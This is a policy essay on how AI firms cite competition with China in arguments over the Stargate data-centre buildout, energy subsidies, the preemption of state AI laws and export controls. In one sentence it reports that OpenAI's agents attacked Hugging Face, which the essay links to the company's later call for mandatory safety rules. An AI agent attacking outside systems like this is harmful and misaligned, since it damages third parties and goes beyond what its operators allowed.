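Autonomous weapons are a more surprising case, because so much of the dispute concerned them. A drone that must work when its radio link is jammed has to carry its own software, and the largest models don't fit on a drone. OpenAI relies on this when it says that its cloud-only deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons. The argument is incomplete, because a model in a data center could still send targets to a swarm over a working link, and Hegseth's strategy calls for AI agents in battle management, including "kill chain execution". But guns that automatically track and fire at incoming missiles have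 defended American ships since the 1980s without a language model, and companies such as Anduril specialize in autonomous systems. The Pentagon could pursue most of what Michael described in his scenarios with such suppliers. By accepting Anthropic's exception, it would for now mainly lose the use of a general-purpose model to coordinate weapons, which is the use Amodei considers least reliable.

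## Stargate and the data-center buildout

The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs are worth up to $200 million each, far less than the labs and their partners are spending on data centers. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank launched Stargate, a company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump presented it at the White House and promised executive orders to make sure it had enough energy.

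SoftBank took charge of Stargate's finances and OpenAI of its operations. Both invested, as did Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, while Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) did not mention China, but said the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect the national security of the United States and its allies.

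In May 2025, OpenAI's head of US policy, Chan Park, asked the Department of Energy for help with data centers on federal land. Park (2025) warned that if the United States didn't move fast, hundreds of billions of dollars would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. That was unlikely, since the United States attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025 and China attracted 5%, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

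### What exists in late 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its 2029 goal of 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States, counting signed contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had signed for 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. At the end of 2025, the servers running OpenAI's services had a total capacity of 1.9 GW, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus with another 10 GW of capacity from a SoftBank company.

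The flagship site is in Abilene, Texas, where the first two buildings were running by March 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the site's size in November. The other entries in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, an April survey of the sites, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, from September. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

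| Site | Status | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Operating, with 824 megawatts for chips and servers | 1.0 million H100-equivalents |
| Abilene expansion | OpenAI dropped it; Microsoft is a partner in a 900-megawatt site next door | |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction; 2 GW expected in late 2028 | 4.2 million H100-equivalents |
| New Mexico | Under construction | 5.1 million H100-equivalents expected in late 2028 |

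Epoch puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion. Oracle owns the chips there. By March 2026 it had more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it brought in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Much of the financial risk therefore falls on OpenAI's partners and their lenders, who would benefit from a government guarantee.

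### The electron gap

On 27 October 2025 Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office to ask for a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year. Lehane (2025) pointed out that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW, and called the difference an "electron gap" that threatened the American lead in AI. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) had used the same figures a month earlier, and the company's *Seizing the AI opportunity* summed up the argument as "Electrons are the new oil".

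The figures are real, but they have little bearing on AI. Capacity is what a plant can produce at full output, and most of what China added was solar and wind power, which reaches full output only part of the time. If 429 GW ran constantly, it would generate about 3,800 terawatt-hours a year. According to JPMorganChase, China's annual generation has grown by a little over 2,500 terawatt-hours in the six years since 2019. That is still more than 11 times the American increase of 221 terawatt-hours.

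Lehane also presented China's power-plant construction as part of its pursuit of AI leadership. China's data centers have a capacity of 31.9 GW. Even running at full power all year, they would use less than 3% of the electricity China generated in 2025. Most of the new plants must be serving homes, factories and transport, and China would have built them without an AI race.

Cheap electricity helps Chinese companies less than one might expect. Power averages 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 18 cents in the United States. At those prices, powering Abilene's chips and servers would cost about $0.7 billion more a year than in China, which is modest next to the $31.2 billion cost of building the site. American data centers can also pay less than the national average. Prices around Dallas are 6 to 8 cents, slightly below those in China's main data-center regions.

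Lehane's argument is stronger on delays. Equipment such as transformers often takes more than two years to arrive, and one transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete. Delays can also lead a lab to drop a project. Financing talks for the Abilene expansion had failed, but The Information reported that the real reason for dropping it was that the site would not have power for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips.

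### Tax credits, permits and the backstop

Lehane asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and the grid's suppliers. The credit covers 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). He also wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and materials, a strategic reserve of copper and other raw materials, and faster reviews under environmental laws. He suggested that officials could cite the national security value of AI infrastructure to speed up reviews on federal land.

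Nine days later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She replied "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, according to Gizmodo's *Why is the AI czar already saying OpenAI won't get a bailout*. A backstop would have left taxpayers with some of the losses if the borrowers could not repay. Tangermann's *No Bailouts* reports that she withdrew the word the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop.

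The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) treats his post as a response to Friar. Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. This fits Lehane's letter, which proposed guarantees for suppliers and a tax credit for data centers.

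It is much harder to reconcile with Park's letter of six months earlier, in which he asked for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and an "AI Supercomputer loan facility" that would pool lending from several federal agencies. Park made the request on behalf of "newer entrants" in general, but OpenAI is a newer entrant than Google or Microsoft. Loans are not guarantees, but a government promise to buy computing power guarantees revenue. OpenAI had wanted this kind of help for data centers and had justified it by competition with China.

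David Sacks ruled out any federal bailout. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes his reason, that the country has at least five major frontier companies and "If one fails, others will take its place." He offered easier permitting and more power generation instead. Sacks believes in the race with China, but he rejected premise 4, the claim that one company's fate affects the gap between the countries, in OpenAI's case. Events in Abilene support his view on a small scale, since Microsoft moved in next door after OpenAI turned down the expansion.

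### Chips limit China, and power limits the United States

JPMorganChase counts 53.7 GW of data-center capacity in the United States, 1.7 times China's. The American advantage in AI computing power is much larger, between five and 16 times by the estimates described earlier, mostly because of chips. China can put up buildings and connect them to the grid quickly, but it can't fill them with enough advanced processors. According to one estimate from early 2025, as many as 80% of its data centers might be idle.

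China can't turn its surplus of electricity into a lead in AI until it can make or buy far more chips. JPMorgan's analysts think a Chinese maker of chipmaking machines is at least a decade from challenging ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field. The electron gap is therefore a reasonable worry for the late 2030s but a weak reason for emergency measures now. American companies are short of chips too, but they also have to wait for power, mostly because of American permits, equipment orders and grid connections.

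We can roughly estimate how much Stargate adds to the American lead. Its original 10 GW would equal almost a fifth of all the data-center capacity now in the country. If the United States lost a fifth of its AI computing power and nobody replaced it, the lead would shrink by about one month, by the rule that each doubling of the compute ratio adds a little over three months. The loss would be smaller if other companies replaced some of the computing power, and could be larger if it fell entirely on the leading lab and its rivals were far behind.

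### What the computing power is for

If the buildout is meant to stay ahead of China, it matters how much of the new capacity trains frontier models. OpenAI gave no breakdown when it launched Stargate or when Park asked for loans, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Epoch thinks experiments take up most of a lab's computing power. JPMorganChase notes that serving a model to millions of users over its lifetime can take more computing power than building it.

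OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, most of whom paid nothing. Its business customer base is growing faster. Friar said that enterprise demand doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and when CNBC asked her about data centers that November, she said OpenAI needed to "keep investing to meet customer demand", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. The government probably accounts for very little of the demand. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract is worth at most $200 million over its term, less than 1% of the cost of the Abilene site.

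A defender of the buildout can answer that the same chips both train models and serve customers. Oracle's first buildings at Abilene did both, and revenue from customers pays for research. In an emergency, a lab could shift capacity from chatbots to training or defense. These are good reasons to value commercial data centers, but because the chips are shared, a tax credit justified by national security would also pay for many ordinary chatbot conversations unless the government attached conditions.

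### Public value and public money

The public can benefit from more computing power in the United States without paying for it. A subsidy adds to the American lead only if companies build something they would not have built without it. American firms spent an estimated $490 billion on AI in 2025, compared with $98 billion by Chinese firms, and OpenAI signed its 10 GW of contracts less than six months after Lehane's letter. If Abilene's full cost had qualified for a 35% credit, taxpayers would have given up about $11 billion for a site that private companies were already building.

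Lehane would reply that a tax credit lowers the cost of capital, so projects that lenders now find too risky could go ahead sooner. Oracle's debt and the failed financing talks give this argument some support. But the lenders' doubts may be justified, and a guarantee would move the risk to taxpayers without making the projects any sounder. Bloomberg's commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* accepts industrial policy in principle but argues that the government should support AI companies only on terms that serve the public.

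The case for helping the suppliers is better. Chinese manufacturers dominate the world market for transformers, switchgear and other parts that every data center needs, and Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals in 2025. A single data-center company has little reason to pay for a spare American supply that would benefit all the others, so the government may have to. Faster permits cost the Treasury almost nothing, but careless reviews would harm the people who live near the new plants and power lines.

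### The fight over sites

Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. By August, 54% told the Pew Research Center that data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The site also lists eight projects that local people or courts had contested, blocked or stopped by November.

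Texas stopped approving permits for gas plants at data centers for about two months that autumn. In the week it resumed, it approved about 5 GW of these plants, including one of nearly 2.6 GW for OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Construction there was already well under way. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause all data-center permits until new safeguards were in place.

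A statewide moratorium would matter more than a two-month pause, since Texas has so many of the largest projects. Some of the capacity would move elsewhere. Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming on the same day that investors' alarm over the election cut the value of the American stock market by about $2.5 trillion. If most states followed Texas, though, companies would run out of places to build, and the effect on American computing power could be serious.

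Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, blames opposition to new data centers on a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign. Transformer reports his claim but cites no evidence for it. Chinese state media may well encourage the opposition, since Beijing would gain if Americans built less. To show that propaganda drives the opposition, Kelly would need to identify the accounts or money behind the campaign and show that it changed people's minds.

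Ordinary grievances explain much of the opposition. Residents near OpenAI's project in Saline, Michigan, worry about the local grid and water supply. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI promised to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, publish their water and power use, and largely stop asking public officials to sign secrecy agreements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) notes that the promise on secrecy covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. That excludes the sites in Abilene, developed by Crusoe, and Shackelford County, developed by Vantage. The pledges are still a better answer to the opposition than Kelly's, because they address complaints that people actually make.

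### Why its defenders say the buildout can't wait

JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest and most consequential American advantage. It is also hard to copy, whereas a Chinese lab can distill a model or learn from a published paper. Because a large data center takes years to build, the decisions companies and officials make in 2026 will largely determine how much computing power the United States has in 2029. If powerful AI arrives around then, as Amodei expects, a government that waited for proof of an emergency would have acted too late. This argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on China racing to AGI.

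Competition with China best justifies public help for the parts of a data center that last. Power plants, transmission lines and transformers take the longest to get and stay useful for decades. Chips arrive faster and age quickly. Nvidia's Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026, is supposed to produce each token at about a tenth of the cost of the chips now at Abilene. Public help that speeds up the grid would still be useful in 2035, whichever country is ahead by then, while a tax credit for a whole data center would go largely to chips that will be obsolete.

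Washington can also protect the lead by limiting China's computing power. American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If export controls had kept all of those chips out, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be three times as large, which by the same rule would add about five months to the lead. No policy could now gain all five months, because many of the chips are already installed or rented. But gaining even a quarter of that time would extend the lead by more than the one month that Stargate's first 10 GW adds.

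## Opposition to regulation

Technology companies have cited competition with China more often to oppose rules that would bind them than to support export controls. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg gave face recognition as an example. He accepted that companies should get special consent for it, but said that Americans had to be able to innovate there "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook shut down its own face recognition system in 2021, citing public concern and unclear rules. The system mostly suggested names for people in photographs, so the shutdown probably gave China little advantage.

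California's SB 1047 led to a much larger fight in 2024. The bill would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to lobby their assembly members against it. Transformer quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

OpenAI made a milder case that August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal rules would better protect America's lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence that the argument about China persuaded him. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53.

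### OpenAI's five requests

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI made five groups of requests and gave each a reason connected to China.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | The connection to China |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption (federal law overriding state law) | A voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department, with protection from state rules on the security of frontier models | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
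| Export controls | Strict controls on China, no caps on computing power for friendly countries, and global bans on Huawei chips | China will pressure poorer countries into adopting its AI |
| Copyright | Continued freedom to train on copyrighted works, and resistance to stricter foreign rules | Chinese developers will use the same works whatever the law says |
| Infrastructure | Government guarantees and purchases, tax credits, power lines and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Communist Party |
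| Government use of AI | Faster security approvals and custom models for classified work | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

The request for preemption rests on a real difference, since California can fine a company that does business there but can do little about a Chinese model that someone downloads. The same is true of fraud and child-protection laws, however, and OpenAI was not asking for relief from those. OpenAI also counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) listed only four states with laws that set some rules for AI across the private sector.

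OpenAI's most dramatic claim was about copyright. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of protected works without permission, and courts are still deciding whether it covers training a model. If Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose fair use, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Losing fair use would not necessarily mean losing the data, because a lab could still buy licenses, as OpenAI already did from several news publishers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate sites, which is 2% to 6% of the $25 billion to $75 billion that Scott Alexander expects GPT-6 to cost to train.

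Licensing the whole web would cost far more, and many owners would be impossible to find, so a strict ruling could slow American labs considerably. This gives the argument about China some force, but it would support a cheap compulsory license about as well as free use. OpenAI is also too quick to assume that Chinese labs face no rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to train on data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, though Beijing may not enforce this strictly against its own companies. American judges have largely sided with developers so far. In March 2026 the White House did too, but it recommended leaving the question to the courts.

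OpenAI's request for faster approval of government use is the easiest to defend. Federal security approval for cloud services took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, an agency that waits a year for approval gets technology that China has already matched. Faster approval would bring OpenAI customers, but the government would also get more current technology, which it needs.

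### A moratorium that lost 99 to 1

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. According to Abiri, the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". At a hearing he held that month, the Democrat Maria Cantwell also said she wanted to win against China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

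The Senate version would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed an amendment to remove this provision, which passed 99 to 1. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, counts this as a defeat for the AI companies. Abiri calls the link between AI leadership and national security a "nearly irresistible argument" against regulation, but it did not stop senators of both parties who wanted to beat China from voting to remove the provision.

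Two months later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor the industry and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for state candidates elsewhere. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China. Its head, Doug Kelly, said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

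The spending shows how much the industry wants to avoid state rules. Whether voters cared about China is less clear. In the November 2026 midterms, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

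### Preemption without a statute

Republican leaders again tried and failed to attach preemption to an unrelated bill, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. David Sacks said that 50 different regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

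OpenAI had conceded in a footnote a year earlier that preemption requires an act of Congress. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described the order as only partly carried out by May, with the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws still stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that Butler runs, replied that the commission has no such power.

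In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months, or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the audit requirement and the ban on state regulation would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

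Their later FRONTIER Act is narrower and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws and letting stronger ones stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". According to Politico, she may go ahead without Obernolte. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. The new House meets in January.

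### Three days for the money

Companies that cite China against safety rules claim that the rules would slow American labs and that the delay would be long enough to matter. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander estimated that current safety laws add about 1% to the cost of training. He began by guessing the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He then assumed OpenAI would spend $25 million on the same work, which is a thousandth or less of the cost of GPT-6. People who work at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher.

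We can convert these percentages into time using the earlier rule that each doubling of the compute ratio adds a little over three months to the American lead. This assumes that money spent on compliance would otherwise have been spent on compute.

| Added cost of training | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 2% (current laws and the next round, by Alexander's estimate) | About 3 days |
| 10% | About 2 weeks |
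| 25% | About 1 month |
| 100% | A little over 3 months |

Strange Loop Canon's comparison with Facebook's legal department, which is 2.5% of the staff, suggests a heavier burden. If the real share were ten times that, the United States would lose about a month of its lead. That would be a real loss, but no one has shown that SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would cause one nearly that large.

Delays can narrow the gap more than added costs do. If a rule held up every American lab's progress by a week, and Chinese labs got half of their progress by copying, the gap would narrow by three and a half days, slightly more than the whole effect of a 2% cost. A rule causes that kind of delay only if it stops a lab from starting its next model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish policies, test for mass-casualty risks and report what they find, and a lab can do most of this while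 training continues. Mandatory tests before release would delay sales, but the lab could use the finished model for its own research in the meantime. Amodei, however, wants Congress to impose a waiting period before such use, with the purpose of slowing research.

Abiri argues that good rules can help innovation, noting that the US drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge fees and set deadlines. But this compares a faster regulator with a slower one, not with no regulator. His figure that 57% of institutional investors see clear rules as the main driver of growth comes from a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the 2010 US banking law, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His examples make it plausible that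 a well-designed AI law would do little harm, but they don't show that it would help American labs outpace Chinese ones.

Alexander suspects that safety laws might increase the lead, partly because SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect their unreleased model weights. Under the earlier assumption that the theft of a lab's newest model would shorten the lead by six months, a law that shortens it by three days would make up for that loss by lowering the chance of theft by less than two percentage points. Disclosure alone may not achieve that. Companies that oppose the law because of China should still count this benefit, since China is the most likely thief.

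### When state laws conflict

At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for computer and communications companies, gave an example of conflicting requirements. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define AI products differently. Schruers expects small companies to suffer most, and some to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

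These costs fall mainly on companies that use AI or build products with it. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, required schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks such laws could help China more than frontier safety rules could, because they discourage small organizations from using AI at all. He argues that China has fewer chips and hopes to win by putting AI to use, so slow American adoption gives it an advantage. His view is consistent with Beijing's target of 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

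The bills in Congress would do little about this problem. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft and their FRONTIER Act would both leave states free to regulate the use of AI, but would restrict state rules on the training and testing of frontier models, where compliance costs little relative to the developers' budgets. A single rule makes sense there, since a lab trains one model for the whole country and would gain nothing from answering to fifty sets of auditors. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who was on the same panel, agreed that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Uniform rules can also be strong, and Butler would have Congress match the strongest protections that states have adopted.

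States can also correct their own laws. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law with one based mainly on notice, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original. EPIC complained that the new version drops important testing requirements.

### What China requires of its own companies

In January 2025 Sacks praised Trump for revoking Biden's order on AI safety, which he said had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". He added, "Obviously not." By then Chinese companies had been working under binding rules on generative AI for 17 months.

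The rules, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers must pass a security assessment, file details of their algorithms with the government and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, along with a demand that output be true and accurate. Baidu, the Chinese search company, still waited about six months to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Abiri says most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies had learned what paperwork to submit, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

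China's rules for releasing a chatbot are stricter than California's, because a Chinese company needs official acceptance before it can offer one to the public, while SB 53 requires disclosure. But the Chinese rules are largely about political content and don't apply to research that a company keeps to itself, so DeepSeek can train a new model without seeking approval. Sacks was wrong if he meant that China had left its companies unregulated, but he may have been right that Beijing would not copy Biden's requirement that developers report safety tests of their most powerful models while still building them.

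Scholars disagree about how much China's rules hold back its AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the rules "quite heavy-handed", and some analysts in China fear that they slow Chinese companies more than Western rules slow Western ones. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks Beijing is deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term advantage. Chinese labs stayed within months of American ones under these rules, so release controls don't necessarily ruin an AI industry, though we don't know how close the labs would have come without them.

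Rijul Gupta, who runs the American AI company Deep Media, cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. He objected to state control, which is a reasonable concern about censorship rules. But if strict regulation is typical of China, it is harder to claim that regulating AI in the United States gives China an advantage.

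### Companies that asked for rules

Anthropic has cited China as often as anyone, but it has supported several laws that its competitors opposed. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Writing in The New York Times in June 2025, he opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt for a technology that was changing so quickly and proposed a national transparency standard instead. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards.

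In March 2025, Google asked the White House for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's submission that month also warned about China's progress, but it did not ask for preemption and focused on security, energy and faster government use of AI.

Anthropic also had an interest in its position. It already published safety policies and tested its models, so a law requiring this would change little for it and would bind competitors who did less. Its support for SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks, but it is still good evidence that a company can fear a Chinese lead and believe that transparency rules would not harm the American lead.

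OpenAI has also changed its position. Its 2025 proposal described cooperation with the government as "purely voluntary", but on 9 September 2026 the company called for mandatory rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI had said since the fight over SB 1047 that safety rules should be federal, so it only dropped the idea that they should be optional. It did so two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack probably had more to do with the change than any new estimate of China's strength.

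### Rules the argument could count against

We can judge whether a rule would help China by asking which American activity it slows. Whistleblower protections, accident reports and published safety plans slow almost nothing. Laws on deepfakes, fraud and chatbots for children, whatever their merits, barely affect how fast a lab trains its next model. Competition with China is a poor reason to oppose any of these measures.

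Competition with China is a better reason to worry about a broad ban on unlicensed training data, rules that keep hospitals and factories from using AI, and waiting periods between generations of models. Waiting periods could shorten the United States' lead by a month or more. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is real might still accept that loss, but would have to weigh it.

After Anthropic previewed Mythos, the Trump administration considered requiring some frontier models to get government clearance before release. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. The administration had cited competition with China in opposing state safety laws, but it considered this much heavier rule because it feared what attackers could do with Mythos. If clearance took three months, American companies would lose sales and the military might get new tools later,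 but the labs could keep working, and Chinese labs would have to wait longer to copy the model.

The argument about China also supports some regulation. In late 2026 members of both parties were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips or renting them abroad. According to Lau and colleagues, the effort gained momentum when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned, under pressure from Trump. Nvidia has long opposed such controls, and it also says it wants America to win.

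## Whether companies apply the argument when it costs them

A company that warns about China while asking for a tax credit or a lighter law may be sincere, but it gives up nothing by making the warning. Its behavior is better evidence of its sincerity when following the same reasoning would lose it customers. Several companies that now want democracies to lead in AI faced that choice earlier, when they were trying to do business in China.

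### Courting Beijing

Google ran a censored Chinese search engine until 2010. It stopped after finding that hackers in China had broken into its systems and targeted the email accounts of human-rights activists. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting by leaving, according to Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window*.

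Seven years later Google tried to return. In December 2017, five months after the State Council published its AI plan, Google announced an AI research center in Beijing. Fei-Fei Li, a chief scientist at Google's cloud business, wrote that "AI and its benefits have no borders". Google engineers were also building Dragonfly, a search app that would hide results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter, Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to drop the project, and in July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended it.

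Google was then withdrawing from Project Maven, its Pentagon contract. General Joseph Dunford, the highest-ranking American officer, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Google denied working with that military. Almost six years later, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, so Google was not simply reacting to the loss of the Chinese market. But by 2025 it no longer had a search business in mainland China that it could lose.

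In 2018 Zuckerberg presented China as a threat while Facebook was still trying to get into the country, which had blocked it since 2009. He had learned Mandarin, and in November 2016 The New York Times reported that the company had built software that could keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places. He warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in April 2018. Three months later Facebook registered a $30 million subsidiary in Hangzhou, China, but the authorities withdrew their approval almost immediately.

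Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on global policy at Facebook until 2017, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies, starting in 2015, to help China compete with American companies. She drew a "straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public and that Meta does not operate its services there today.

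Sarah Wynn-Williams was testifying to Congress about events she says she witnessed, but Facebook had fired her and she was promoting a hostile memoir. The weakest part of her account is the "straight line" she drew from briefings she says Facebook gave Chinese officials, starting in 2015, to China's military use of Meta's Llama model. The Chinese researchers used weights that anyone could download, so they did not need a briefing from 2015. Meta responded that it does not operate its services in China, but about $18 billion of its 2024 revenue, roughly 11%, came from Chinese advertisers trying to reach customers abroad.

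Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, and former members of the lab now hold senior positions at DeepSeek and the facial recognition company SenseTime. Reuters reports that Microsoft considered leaving the country in 2023 because some executives thought the political risk was too great for the return. It stayed partly because it made good money serving Chinese companies that operate abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and partly because it wanted to keep hiring Chinese engineers.

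Microsoft also considered closing the lab, but in 2024 it instead offered to relocate 1,000 top engineers to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted, and many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology firms. A company that pulls out of China on principle can therefore strengthen its Chinese competitors.

Microsoft began talking about a contest with China while its Chinese business was booming. Brad Smith argued for the spread view before the Senate in May 2025. Two months later Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told a sales meeting that the best AI was coming from the west coast of the United States and the east coast of China, and that Microsoft was the only company "bringing those two places together".

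### What belief would cost

Suppose a company's leaders really believed that Chinese labs were close behind and that the Communist Party would misuse a lead. They would have reason to take five steps at their own expense:

1. Support export controls on chips, even if the controls hurt the company's sales or its suppliers, because a shortage of chips holds China back.
2. Protect model weights against a foreign intelligence service as well as against ordinary criminals.
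3. Refuse customers whom the Communist Party can give orders to, because they could distill the models or pass on what the models can do.
4. Keep dangerous models closed, because the Chinese military can download published weights too.
5. Tell the government and other labs about thefts and intrusions, even embarrassing ones.

Someone who holds the spread view expects to win by selling, so he could reject the first and third steps without contradicting himself. He would still have reason to take the second and fifth.

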